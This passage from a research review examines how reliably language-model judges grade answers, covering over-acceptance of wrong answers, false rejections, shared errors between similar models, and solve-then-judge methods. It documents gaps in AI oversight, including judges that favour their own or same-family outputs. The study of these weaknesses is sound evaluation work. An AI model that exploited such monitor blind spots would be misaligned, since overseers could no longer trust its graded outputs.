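Part of the reason is that weaker models make obvious mistakes more often. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini check wrong answers for contradictions, basic errors and missing final answers. Stronger models' wrong answers had these flaws less often. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B had to find the probability that two numbers drawn from the first six primes have an even sum. It noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, then counted those sums as even and gave a probability of 1. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected the answer.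 A judge could spot that contradiction without working out the correct probability, 13/18.

### Solving wrongly and rejecting a correct answer

A judge that works out its own answer can make the opposite mistake. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. The task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. Bob picks from six balls, two of which are the colour Alice moved, so the answer is 1/3.

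Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, got this right. GPT-4o, as the judge, agreed that there were six possible draws and two favourable ones, but then decided that the answer should be 1/5 and marked the response incorrect.

Zhou and colleagues measured how common such cases are by sampling 5,000 correct answers at each level of difficulty and examining GPT-4o's verdicts on them. GPT-4.1-mini read GPT-4o's explanations for the answers it wrongly rejected. Using the correct answer, GPT-4.1-mini checked whether GPT-4o had worked out any of the solution itself and whether that work contained a mistake. The share of false rejections with such a mistake rose with difficulty and was 39.1% for the hard set, the figure given earlier.

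Even that figure may overstate how often a solving mistake caused the rejection, because a judge may reject an answer for some other reason and then write a faulty justification. It would help to know how often GPT-4o made the same kind of mistake when explaining answers it correctly accepted. If it did so nearly as often, solving mistakes would explain little about why it rejected the others.

The wider pattern does support the explanation. The true positive rate fell on harder problems, while the true negative rate showed no consistent trend. Both results are consistent with the formula for a judge that compares answers with its own. In mathematics, the pattern also held for the much larger Qwen3-235B, and for Qwen2.5-72B under two other prompts.

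Reasoning models behaved differently. On harder problems, the reasoning versions of Qwen3 8B and 32B accepted a larger share of wrong answers and also rejected a larger share of correct ones.

The same judge can make these false rejections and also show the over-acceptance that Lin and colleagues found. In a made-up example, only 20 of 100 answers to hard questions are correct, and a judge accepts 12 of those and 40 of the 80 wrong answers. It rejects 40% of the correct answers, yet it accepts 52 answers in total when only 20 are correct, an excess of 32 percentage points.

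### Sharing the candidate's mistake

A judge that has solved a question wrongly may accept a wrong answer because it made the same mistake. In Chen and colleagues' formula, the judge's AUC falls as this happens more often.

Models tend to share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Models agreed in their errors substantially more when they were individually accurate, came from the same developer or used the same base architecture. Some wrong options may be closer to the truth and so attract better models, but a judge drawn to such an option will still accept the mistake.

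Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether this kind of similarity affects verdicts. They measured similarity with a statistic that has the same form as Cohen's kappa and calculates expected agreement from the two models' accuracies.

For two models with solving accuracies a and b on questions with k options, the expected agreement is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(k − 1). The first term covers cases where both are right, and the second covers evenly spread mistakes that happen to coincide. Two models that each solve 60% of ten-option questions should agree 38% of the time. If they agree 60% of the time, their similarity is 0.36. (The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option, instead of only its final choice.)

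Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions, without reference answers. They measured similarity and solving accuracy on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Judges accepted a larger share of answers from models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. More accurate models also tend to be more similar to a capable judge, but after adjusting for accuracy the correlation was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge.

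Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice versions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama 51%. The judge seems to have been too generous to both models, but much more so to the one from its own family.

A judge that compares answers with its own will accept more of a similar model's correct answers as well as more of its mistakes, so a higher acceptance rate doesn't measure how many more mistakes it accepts. Goel and colleagues note that their correlations don't establish a cause, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without harming its abilities.

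*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) gives more direct evidence because it examines wrong answers separately. In 24 of its pairings, the candidate and judge were different models from the same family, and in 108 they came from different families. In both groups, judges accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions resembled the candidate's. Judges were also biased towards accepting wrong answers from themselves and from other models in their family. Strong reasoning models gained the least from checking their own work and the most from a judge in another family.

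Choosing a judge from another family should therefore help, but different developers' models also share mistakes. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. This is another possible reason why judges miss strong candidates' errors. Qwen2.5-72B rejected only 17% of Qwen3-32B's wrong answers, and the two models may have shared some of those mistakes. But Zhou and colleagues found that nearly all judges rejected a smaller share of wrong answers from stronger candidates, so belonging to the same family can't be the only explanation.

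Adding more judges helps less when their errors are correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The usual formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. By this formula, the ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and even an unlimited panel with the same correlation would be equivalent to fewer than five. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that when judges graded against a list of criteria, their errors remained correlated across vendors and with each vendor's higher-tier model.

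Programming is a partial counterexample. *Coding Triangle* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studied 200 competition problems and found that models' wrong programs tended to fail the same tests, with similarity scores mostly above 0.8. But two programs can score 0.8 without failing any of the same tests, for example if each fails a different one of 20. Still, human programmers' wrong submissions were much more varied by the same measure.

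DeepSeek-V3's accuracy in judging its own programs rose on the hardest problems, while its accuracy on human programs kept falling. If shared mistakes always led to acceptance, it should have been worst at judging its own failed programs. Zhang and colleagues take the rise as a sign that the model can recognise its own mistakes. It may instead reject more programs when a problem looks hard. Nearly all of its own programs for such problems would be wrong, so rejecting more of them would raise its accuracy even if it could not find the faults.

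### How the format and prompt affect the errors

How a judge is asked for a verdict affects which of these errors it can make. The table lists the most likely error for each set-up when the judge cannot solve the question.

| Set-up | Likely error | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Single grading without a reference | Accepts wrong answers | Good: an excess for all eleven of Lin and colleagues' judges |
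| Two answers, with "both" and "neither" allowed | Misses that both are wrong, or backs the stronger candidate | Good for mathematics, but the cause is uncertain |
| Two answers, forced choice | Picks the answer that looks better or comes in a favoured position | Indirect for appearance, direct for position |
| Judge compares the answer with its own solution | Rejects correct answers | Moderate: solving mistakes appear in many false rejections |
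| Judge resembles the candidate | Accepts shared mistakes | Good for the pattern, weak for the cause |

Forcing a judge to choose between two answers stops it from accepting both but doesn't add to its knowledge, so the answers' appearance and position may influence it more. Telling the judge to solve the problem first should shift its errors towards rejecting correct answers. Zhou and colleagues found the same trends with and without that instruction, but that doesn't show whether it made the judge stricter overall. A strict cut-off for acceptance can also make a judge reject correct answers, as it did in Yue and Vance's experiment.

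It is hardest to explain why a judge accepts a well-written wrong answer from a strong candidate. The judge might tend to accept answers in general, it might accept this one because it reads well, or it might have made the same mistake itself. Recording the judge's own answer would help separate these explanations. If the judge accepts a wrong answer that differs from its own, a shared final answer cannot be the reason. Lin and colleagues already have the answers needed for this comparison.

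## When a judge can check an answer it could not produce

Many answers are easier to check than to find, which Zhou and colleagues call "verification asymmetry". This is the main objection to the claim that a judge must be able to solve a problem to grade it. A judge that can test an answer directly doesn't need to produce its own, so its solving accuracy doesn't limit how well it grades.

### Answers that contain their own test

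Suppose the task is to write 8,051 as the product of two smaller whole numbers. A solver who tries the prime numbers in order fails 22 times before reaching 83, which works. A judge given the answer 83 × 97 can check it with one multiplication (8,300 − 249 = 8,051). The wrong answer 79 × 103 is quicker to reject, because its product ends in 7 instead of 1.

A judge might never find the factors of 8,051 but still multiply correctly 95% of the time. It would accept 95% of correct answers and almost no wrong ones, since a multiplication error would have to produce exactly 8,051 for a wrong answer to pass. Its balanced accuracy would be about 0.975. Chen and colleagues' formula would give 0.5 for a judge that never solves the problem, but they do not apply it to tasks with answers this simple to check.

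A judge can check a proposed root of an equation without solving the equation. To check whether 5 is a root of x³ − 6x² + 3x + 10 = 0, the judge substitutes 5 for x and gets 125 − 150 + 15 + 10 = 0, so 5 is a root. Substituting 4 gives −10, so 4 is not a root.

However, this check shows only that the numbers given are roots, not that the list is complete. If the question asks for every root and the candidate answers "2 and 5", both numbers pass, but the answer is wrong because −1 is also a root. To know that "−1, 2 and 5" is complete, the judge must also know that a cubic equation has at most three roots.

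The form of the answer also affects how easily a judge can check it. An answer that wrongly claims 8,051 is prime gives the judge no factors to multiply, so the judge has to look for a factor itself.

Sometimes the candidate can supply the missing evidence. Zhou and colleagues mention convex optimisation, where a short calculation called a dual certificate proves that no better solution exists. For example, the task might be to maximise x + y while 2x + y is at most 5 and x + 2y is at most 4. A judge can easily confirm that x = 2 and y = 1 obey both limits and give a total of 3, but not that 3 is the maximum. If the candidate adds "sum the two limits", the judge gets 3x + 3y ≤ 9, so x + y cannot exceed 3.

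### Facts and bare letters

Other answers give a judge almost nothing to check. One trivia question asks where in England the actor Nigel Hawthorne was born, and a judge can't test the correct answer, Coventry, by putting it back into the question. A bare letter on a multiple-choice test, such as "C", comes with no reasons, so the judge has to solve the question to grade it.

Kim and colleagues (2024) ran an early test on trivia in *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation*. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 answered 905 questions. They then graded one another's answers, and those of a weaker open model, Vicuna-13B, without a reference answer. The researchers marked every answer by hand. The last two columns of the table come from their published counts.

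| Judge | Solving accuracy | Judging accuracy | Correct answers accepted, questions it missed | Wrong answers accepted, questions it solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 79% | 62% | 73% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 80% | 78% | 20% |
| PaLM-2 | 66% | 70% | 89% | 84% |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less accurate at judging answers than at answering the questions themselves, while PaLM-2 was slightly more accurate at judging. Most of the shortfall came from judging Vicuna's answers, which often continued into new, unrequested quiz questions. GPT-4 judged the other two models' answers with 87–88% accuracy and Vicuna's with 64%.

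Oh and colleagues were more surprised that the judges accepted most of the correct answers to questions they had missed themselves. This could reflect knowledge, because a model may recognise a name it failed to recall. It could also be luck, because a judge that accepts nearly everything will accept the correct answers too.

Luck better explains the results for two of the judges, PaLM-2 and GPT-3.5. PaLM-2 accepted 89% of the correct answers to questions it had missed, but it also accepted 84% of the wrong answers to questions it had solved, which should have been easier to reject. GPT-3.5's two rates are almost as close together. GPT-4 accepted 78% of the correct answers to questions it had missed, and a habit of accepting answers can't easily explain this because it accepted far fewer wrong answers to questions it had solved. But the 78% is based on only 45 answers, and Oh and colleagues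 do not report how many wrong answers GPT-4 accepted on the questions it had missed, so we can't tell how much of its success came from recognizing correct answers.

A judge can sometimes test even a factual answer. GPT-4 answered that B and E are the only musical notes with no flats (the expected answer is C and F), then rightly rejected the same answer when judging it. A judge can rule that answer out by thinking of B flat, a common note.

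### Rejecting a solution and certifying it

A worked solution gives the judge more to check than a final answer does, because the judge can compare each step with the ones before it. The judge can reject the solution if it finds one false step, which it may do without knowing how to finish the problem. To accept the solution, it has to confirm every step and check that no case is missing.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well AI models solve problems and how well they check solutions, using 80 recent olympiad problems. Most of the problems asked for open-ended answers such as proofs. OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions, which were divided into 1,860 steps. Fifty-two annotators, most with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, labelled every step, with the official solutions available for reference.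 The labelling took more than 500 hours.

The annotators marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked justification or relied on an earlier wrong step. By this rule, 58% of the steps were correct, but only 42 of the 200 solutions were correct throughout. Some of the 780 wrong steps count as wrong only because they rely on an earlier wrong step, so a judge that finds the first error can reject the steps that depend on it without finding any other error.

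Pandit and colleagues then had 29 models judge the steps without a reference. GPT-5, the best of them, flagged at least one step in 93.7% of the flawed solutions. Calculations from the published scores show that its first flagged step was the true first error in 67.7% of those solutions. The two figures were 90.5% and 51.3% for Gemini, and 58.9% and 24.0% for Claude. A judge can therefore reject the right proofs but often give the wrong reason, which matters to anyone who plans to use its comments to repair them.

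A judge can also reject a correct proof because of a false alarm on a single step. GPT-5 accepted 94.4% of correct steps. If its false alarms were spread randomly across steps, it would accept a correct nine-step proof only 59% of the time. It actually accepted 85.7% of the correct solutions, so its false alarms must be concentrated in a few solutions.

Weaker judges instead failed by accepting almost everything. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general identity but proved it only at a single point. The human annotators caught the gap, but ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B passed the step without mentioning it. Pandit and colleagues found that the judges' ranking roughly followed their mathematical ability, and they suggest that verifying a solution may require some ability to solve problems. This finding is more consistent with the argument that grading requires solving than with the objection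 to it.

### Whether models verify better than they solve

Pandit and colleagues also infer, more hopefully, that verifiers may not need to be as powerful as the models they check. They had each of the three candidates judge its own solutions. For every problem, they compared the model's solving rate (the share of its steps that the annotators marked correct) with its verification rate (the share of steps on which its verdict agreed with the annotators'). The verification rate was higher on all but a few problems.

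The comparison is much too easy to pass. Suppose a model writes ten steps and six are correct, so its solving rate is 60%. If it then accepts every step, its verdict is right on those six, and its verification rate is also 60%. Catching just one of the four errors raises the rate to 70%, although the model has missed the other three. In general,

verification rate − solving rate = (1 − s) × TNR − s × (1 − TPR),

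where s is the solving rate. The verification rate is higher whenever the model catches more wrong steps than it rejects correct ones.

The next table applies this to the published rates for all 1,860 steps. The agreement column is a calculation from those rates.

| Judge | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Balanced accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 86.5% | 87.8% |
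| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 83.4% | 84.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 70.6% | 74.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 56.2% | 63.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.4% | 10.1% | 54.3% | 61.4% |
| Accepts every step | 100% | 0% | 50% | 58.1% |

Llama 3.3 70B missed nine in ten wrong steps, yet its agreement rate was still higher than 58.1%, the share of steps that were correct. By the standard of the original comparison, it would count as better at verifying than the candidates were at solving.

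The balanced accuracy scores still support part of the claim. GPT-5, Gemini and Claude all detected real errors and scored well above a judge that accepts every answer. But a judge with no skill would score 50% on balanced accuracy, while a solver with no skill would score 0%, so the gap between the two scores does not show that verifying is easier than solving.

Claude's results on whole solutions are better evidence. Only 4 of the 72 solutions it wrote were correct, but as a judge it accepted 41 of the 42 correct solutions in the set and rejected 93 of the 158 flawed ones. GPT-5 or Gemini must therefore have written at least 37 of the correct solutions it accepted.

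Claude's own flawed solutions were easier to catch than the other models', which could make it look like a better judge than it is. But even if Claude had rejected all 68 of its own flawed solutions, it would have accepted only 65 of the other models' 90 flawed solutions (72%), compared with at least 37 of their 38 correct ones. So Claude could, to some degree, tell good proofs from bad ones on problems it mostly failed to solve. Some of this gap may reflect the difficulty of the problems, since correct proofs tend to belong to easier ones.

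In Son and colleagues' study of research mathematics, judges did somewhat better than chance at telling right from wrong solutions to the same problem, so differences in difficulty between problems cannot explain the result. Together, the two studies suggest that judges have a modest ability to check proofs they could not write.

### Grading competition proofs

Deciding how many points a flawed proof deserves is harder than deciding whether it is flawed. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors, such as a lemma used without justification, in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. This gave 48 solutions with human grades from 0 to 7.

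Quadratic weighted kappa measures agreement between graders. It is a version of Cohen's kappa in which a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. Two human experts reached 0.76 on this measure, and the best of 14 models reached 0.53 when it saw only the problem and the solution. Mahdavi and colleagues got 0.36 and 0.43 from Gemini 2.5 Pro on their two sets of proofs, with a single prompt and no reference.

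Ospanov and colleagues say the scores were low because a judge without a reference has to derive a correct solution and then grade against it. Their experiment does not test that explanation, because they did not compare judges that could solve a problem with judges that could not. Another, simpler cause is that the human grades followed a marking scheme that fixed how many points each part was worth. A judge without the scheme could find every planted error and still give the wrong score.

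When Ospanov and colleagues gave the models both the reference solution and the marking scheme, kappa rose by only 0.06 on average, and every model stayed below 0.70. This is surprising because the flawed proofs were edited versions of the reference solutions and should have been easy to compare with them. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B did worse with the extra material, as they often failed to follow the reference and invented content instead. The figures are imprecise because they rest on only six underlying problems, but they suggest that these models have trouble both finding a long proof and reading one closely.

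Groups that need dependable grades still use human graders. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes MathArena, a platform for testing models on mathematics, and its panel of AI judges for grading proofs. Because such judges have substantial biases, the MathArena team then reviewed all the solutions by hand.

### Answers to questions nobody has solved

The objection would matter most for open questions, where no one can supply a reference answer. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 unanswered questions, on subjects from mathematics to science fiction, from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They wanted AI judges to filter out bad answers before experts reviewed the rest.

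Nie and colleagues tested AI judges on 500 questions with known answers from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by specialists. OpenAI's o3 answered 20% of the questions correctly, and its verdicts on other models' answers were right 65% of the time. The researchers take this gap as support for the idea that checking is easier than answering.

Again, the two percentages are not comparable. The published figures imply that only 65 (13%) of the 500 answers Nie and colleagues used to compare judging methods were correct. A judge that rejected every answer would therefore be 87% accurate, which is better than any method they tried. The table shows four of the methods, with rejection rates and balanced accuracies calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

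| Judge | Accuracy | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Balanced accuracy | Accepted answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple prompt | 21.6% | 90.8% | 11.3% | 51.0% | 13.3% |
| o3, simple prompt | 58.1% | 78.5% | 55.1% | 66.8% | 20.7% |
| o3, three stages | 81.7% | 34.4% | 88.7% | 61.5% | 31.0% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three stages, both must accept | 85.4% | 24.6% | 94.5% | 59.6% | 40.0% |
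| Rejects every answer | 87.0% | 0% | 100% | 50.0% | – |

In the three-stage method, the judge first guesses the question from the answer and compares its guess with the real question. It then checks facts and logic, and finally judges whether the answer is correct. It runs each stage three times, and an answer has to pass every time.

The stricter methods had lower balanced accuracy than o3's simple prompt, but they are better for choosing which answers an expert should read. Of the 40 answers that o3 and Gemini both accepted, 16 were correct, whereas an expert who read 40 answers chosen at random would find about five correct ones. However, requiring both judges to accept an answer also excluded three quarters of the correct answers.

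With the simple prompt, o3's balanced accuracy of 66.8% is higher than the 60% that Chen and colleagues' formula gives for a judge that solves 20% of free-text questions. This does not prove that o3 could check answers it could not produce, because the 65 correct answers could mostly be answers to the easier questions, which o3 had solved itself. Nie and colleagues do not report o3's verdicts separately for the questions it missed.

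The three-stage o3 judge accepted answers to 144 of the unsolved questions. Experts or the people who had asked the questions checked 91 of these and found correct answers to 10, or 11%, compared with 31% in the test set. The judge could still be just as accurate as before, because harder questions get fewer correct answers, and wrong answers then make up more of what it accepts. If it still accepts 34.4% of correct answers and 11.3% of wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are correct falls from 31% to 11% when the share of all answers that are correct falls from 13% to 4%.

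Many of the false acceptances occurred because the judge did not detect that the candidate answers cited references that do not exist. A person could have caught these by searching a library catalogue, without knowing how to answer the question.

### What makes an answer checkable

A judge can grade a problem it cannot solve when it can test the answer against the question, the test requires only skills the judge has, and the test covers everything the question asks. The table sorts the examples by how fully they meet these conditions.

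| Answer | What the judge can test | What it still has to find or know |
|---|---|---|
| Two factors of a number | Their product | Nothing |
| Roots of an equation | Each root, by substitution | Whether the list is complete |
| A best solution with a certificate | The limits and the bound | Nothing |
| A worked proof | Each step | Whether the proof covers every case |
| A claim that a number is prime | Any factor the judge tries | Whether another factor exists |
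| A short fact | Very little, without a source | The fact |
| A bare multiple-choice letter | Nothing | The whole solution |

The evidence is much stronger for some rows than for others. The first three follow from arithmetic, provided that the judge actually carries out the test. For worked proofs, the experiments show a limited advantage, which is larger for detecting that a proof contains an error than for confirming that it is correct. For short facts, it is unclear from Oh and colleagues' data whether GPT-4 had any advantage.

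Developers can sometimes make a task easier to check by asking the candidate for its working instead of a multiple-choice letter, or for a source along with a fact. But working can mislead judges, who often miss the mistakes in strong candidates' solutions. Checking an answer by multiplication or substitution is safer, because a well-written explanation cannot change the result.

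## Making the judge solve the problem first

A judge can check only a few answers by multiplication or substitution. For the rest, a common remedy is solve-then-judge, in which the judge works out its own answer before giving a verdict. This should make the judge harder to mislead with a well-written mistake, but it may also lead the judge to reject a correct answer because its own is wrong.

### How the variants work

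The simplest variant uses one prompt, which contains the question, the candidate's response and instructions for the judge to solve the question, compare the two answers and then give a verdict. This requires only some extra text. However, the judge can see the response while it works, so it may copy the candidate's mistakes into its own solution.

A self-written reference prevents that copying, because the judge answers the question before it sees the response. But a mistake in that answer affects the judge's verdict on every response to the question.

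In a strict version, the judge accepts a response only if it matches the answer the judge has already given. Gozel (2026) calls this commit-first judging in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*. It prevents good writing from swaying the judge, but the judge also cannot notice when the candidate's answer is better than its own.

A judge can use less compute by writing its own reference answer to each question once and reusing it than by solving the question again in every grading prompt. If ten candidates each answer 100 questions, this reduces the number of solutions the judge writes from 1,000 to 100, although it still has to make 1,000 comparisons.

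The judge can also attempt each question several times and use its most common answer as the reference. This protects against occasional slips, but five attempts take five times as much compute as one. It also lowers accuracy on questions where the judge usually makes the same mistake. Suppose all its wrong attempts at a question give the same answer. If 60% of its attempts are correct, the majority of five is correct 68% of the time, but if 40% are correct, the majority is correct only 32% of the time. When the wrong attempts differ from one another, the correct answer can be the most common one even if it appears in fewer than half of the attempts.

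Finally, developers can train a judge to reason before giving its verdict, so that it doesn't need a prompt telling it to. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026; unrelated to the verification study by Zhou and colleagues) mentions "generative verifiers", which are trained to solve a problem before judging an answer to it. *RM-R1* (2025) describes judges trained to write out grading criteria and reasons first. These judges matched or beat other reward models on three public benchmarks. Three parts of the training proved necessary: sorting requests by type of task, learning from high-quality examples of reasoning, and reinforcement learning. These results don't show how much a judge gains from solving the problem first.

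### The first test, on ten mathematics questions

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tried both asking the judge to solve the problem within the grading prompt and giving it a reference answer it had written itself. GPT-4 graded pairs of answers that two early open models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, had given to ten mathematics questions. It saw each pair in both orders, which gave 20 verdicts per prompt. A verdict counted as a failure if GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct.

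| Prompt | Failures |
|---|---|
| Standard grading prompt | 14 of 20 |
| Solve the question first, in the same prompt | 6 of 20 |
| Self-written reference | 3 of 20 |

When GPT-4 solved the question inside the grading prompt, its working often contained exactly the same mistake as the answers it was grading, so Zheng and colleagues moved the solving to a separate step.

The drop from 14 failures to three is large even for such a small test. The difference between six and three could easily be due to chance, especially since each question counts twice.

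The test also measured only one kind of error. A judge with a wrong reference tends to reject correct answers, and Zheng and colleagues did not count those rejections. Krumdick and colleagues found errors in GPT-4's reference answers for MT-Bench, so GPT-4 was at real risk of rejecting correct answers when it judged with its own references.

### Keeping the judge's answer independent

Requiring a judge to write down its own answer before making any comparison can work much better than just telling it to recompute the answer. Zhou gave Alibaba's Qwen3-4B a set of unusually convincing wrong answers to school mathematics questions. The judge accepted 71.9% of them when the prompt told it to recompute the answer and reject the response if unsure. It accepted only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer first, even though the response was still visible. Hiding the response while the judge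 solved the question gave the same rate.

Zhou reasons, as Chen and colleagues do in their formula, that a judge that compares each answer with its own independent one accepts a wrong answer only when its own is also wrong. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of these questions, so an independent judge of its ability should have accepted at most 7% of the wrong answers. The judge accepted 71.9%, so it was either copying from the response or not comparing the two answers.

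These results come from questions that the judge could nearly always solve. Its success when it could see the response does not rule out the copying that Zheng and colleagues saw in GPT-4, and a judge may be more likely to copy on questions it cannot easily solve.

Zhou also tested the method on programming problems, where judges chose one of 16 programs. The smallest judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, approved its chosen programs 59 percentage points more often than they worked. Committing to its own solution first widened this gap to 64 points, because most of its solutions were wrong. The same step narrowed the gap from 38 points to 23 for a judge with 8 billion parameters.

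### Self-written references on the finance questions

Krumdick and colleagues had judges write their own reference answers to the questions from BFF-Bench and MT-Bench. They used the same prompt as for the human-written references, so the judge always read that its own answer was correct. The table shows how Cohen's kappa changed when the judge had its own answer instead of no reference.

| Judge | Pairwise, solved | Pairwise, missed | Single, solved | Single, missed |
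|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.51 → 0.78 | 0.28 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.52 | 0.21 → 0.24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.48 → 0.74 | 0.27 → 0.19 | 0.62 → 0.54 | 0.21 → 0.34 |
| Phi-4 | 0.60 → 0.83 | 0.22 → 0.13 | 0.48 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.12 → 0.45 | 0.16 → 0.09 | 0.31 → 0.37 | 0.13 → 0.29 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.34 → 0.45 | 0.10 → 0.08 | 0.23 → 0.29 | 0.26 → 0.21 |

In pairwise grading, each of the five judges' agreement with people rose on the questions that judge had solved and fell on the ones it had missed. The drops are small compared with their uncertainty. For example, GPT-4o's two values on missed questions have margins of error of 0.15 and 0.17. The evidence for a drop is that agreement fell for all five judges, but they graded the same responses, so they are not five independent tests.

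The gains on solved questions are also uncertain, because these figures come from the first version of the paper, from March 2025. In the April 2026 revision, GPT-4o scores 0.78 on solved questions without a reference, the same as it scored with a self-written reference in the first version. Llama and Qwen also score higher without a reference in the revision than they did with their own answers in the first version. The large gains may therefore be due in large part to low starting scores.

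As in the tests without a reference, both effects probably look larger because each judge also graded its own response. Here, the judge was comparing that response with itself. Krumdick and colleagues warn that judges favour their own responses more when they use a reference they wrote themselves than when they have no reference.

In single grading, by contrast, agreement on missed questions rose for four of the five judges. One reason may be that a wrong reference is less harmful when many of the responses are also wrong. In a pair, the correct response can't match a wrong reference, but the incorrect one might. In single grading, a mismatch often leads the judge to reject a response that is in fact wrong. The references may also have been partly right, because the human graders marked an answer wrong if any part of it was wrong.

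Phi-4's results show how an overall score can mislead. When Phi-4 had its own answer as a reference, its kappa in single grading rose from 0.27 to 0.47 across all questions. But it fell by 0.01 on the questions Phi-4 had solved and rose by only 0.05 on those it had missed. Most of the overall gain must come from treating the two groups differently. Phi-4 probably rejected more responses to the questions it had missed, where more of the responses were wrong. That raises the overall kappa without making Phi-4 much better at telling right from wrong answers to the same question.

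### What comparison gains and loses

A made-up example shows when comparing every response with the judge's own answer is worthwhile. A candidate answers 100 free-text questions. The judge can solve 60 of them, and the candidate gets 57 of those right. The judge fails the other 40, of which the candidate gets 24 right.

Suppose the judge first grades the answers directly. On the questions it can solve, it accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones. On the questions it cannot solve, it accepts 80% of correct answers but rejects only 30% of wrong ones.

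If the judge accepts only answers that match its own, it gets all 60 verdicts right on the questions it can solve. On the other 40, its own answer is wrong, so it rejects all 24 correct answers. It also rejects all 16 wrong ones, as long as it never makes the same mistake as the candidate.

| | Direct judging | Comparison with own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts, 60 solved questions | 53.7 | 60 |
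| Right verdicts, 40 missed questions | 24 | 16 |
| Right verdicts, all questions | 77.7 | 76 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11.8 | 0 |
| Correct answers rejected | 10.5 | 24 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.62 | 0.85 |

Direct judging gets slightly more verdicts right, but comparison has a much higher balanced accuracy because it catches all 19 wrong answers. The better choice depends on whether accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one does more harm. Comparison is better for someone who plans to use the accepted answers without further checks. It may be a worse choice when the verdicts are used to train a model, since Yue and Vance found that false rejections can teach a model to withhold facts it knows.

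For the total number of right verdicts, there is a break-even point. Comparison gains 10.5 percentage points of accuracy on questions the judge solves (from 89.5% to 100%) and loses 20 points on questions it misses (from 60% to 40%). If g is the share of questions the judge solves, the two methods are equally accurate when

0.105 × g = 0.20 × (1 − g),

which gives g = 0.66. With these rates, the judge has to solve about 66% of the questions before comparison gets more verdicts right.

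Shared mistakes raise the break-even point. If the judge makes the same mistake as the candidate on four of the 16 questions that both get wrong, comparing answers gives only 72 correct verdicts, and the judge has to solve about 74% of the questions to break even.

A weaker candidate has the opposite effect. On questions the judge misses, comparison is right whenever the candidate is wrong, while direct judging tends to accept too many wrong answers. If the candidate is right on fewer than about 47% of those questions, comparison does better both on the questions the judge solves and on those it misses, so it does better overall however few the judge can solve.

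### Why the correlation has to rise

Lin and colleagues proposed self-written references to bring judging ability closer to solving ability. They put the judge's own earlier answer in the prompt as the reference and told the judge to solve the question again before comparing all the answers. They compared this with their standard prompt, in which the judge solved the question only while grading.

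When judges used their own answers, the partial correlation between solving a question and judging it correctly rose by about 0.35 on average. On MMLU-Pro, it rose from 0.13–0.29 across the eleven judges to 0.41–0.59. Lin and colleagues conclude that solving accuracy reliably predicts judging accuracy under this condition.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the correlation would rise even if the judge became less accurate. If the judge only compares the candidate's answer with its own, its verdict is always right on questions it solved and wrong on questions it missed but the candidate got right.

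In the 100-question example, the partial correlation rises from 0.18 with direct judging to 0.93 with comparison, while the number of correct verdicts falls from 77.7 to 76. A higher correlation shows that the judges followed their own answers, not that they graded better.

The highest correlations support this explanation. On the writing task, the correlation for Llama 3.1 405B rose from 0.44 to 0.93. That task has only two possible answers, so a judge's wrong answer always differs from a correct candidate's answer and matches a wrong one. If the judge graded strictly by comparing the candidate's answer with its own, it would grade correctly only when it had solved the question correctly, and the correlation would be 1.

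On MMLU-Pro, writing their own reference answers raised judges' F1 above that of the standard prompt only if they solved more than about 50% of the questions. Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to vary between datasets and warn that a judge may penalise a correct response because it does not match the judge's own wrong answer.

The choice of measure also affects the threshold. In the 100-question example, direct judging scores higher on F1 (0.86 to 0.83), but comparison scores much higher on balanced accuracy. The example's 66% also need not match the 50% on MMLU-Pro, since Lin and colleagues' judges had different error rates and graded different candidates.

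### A trial on programming tasks

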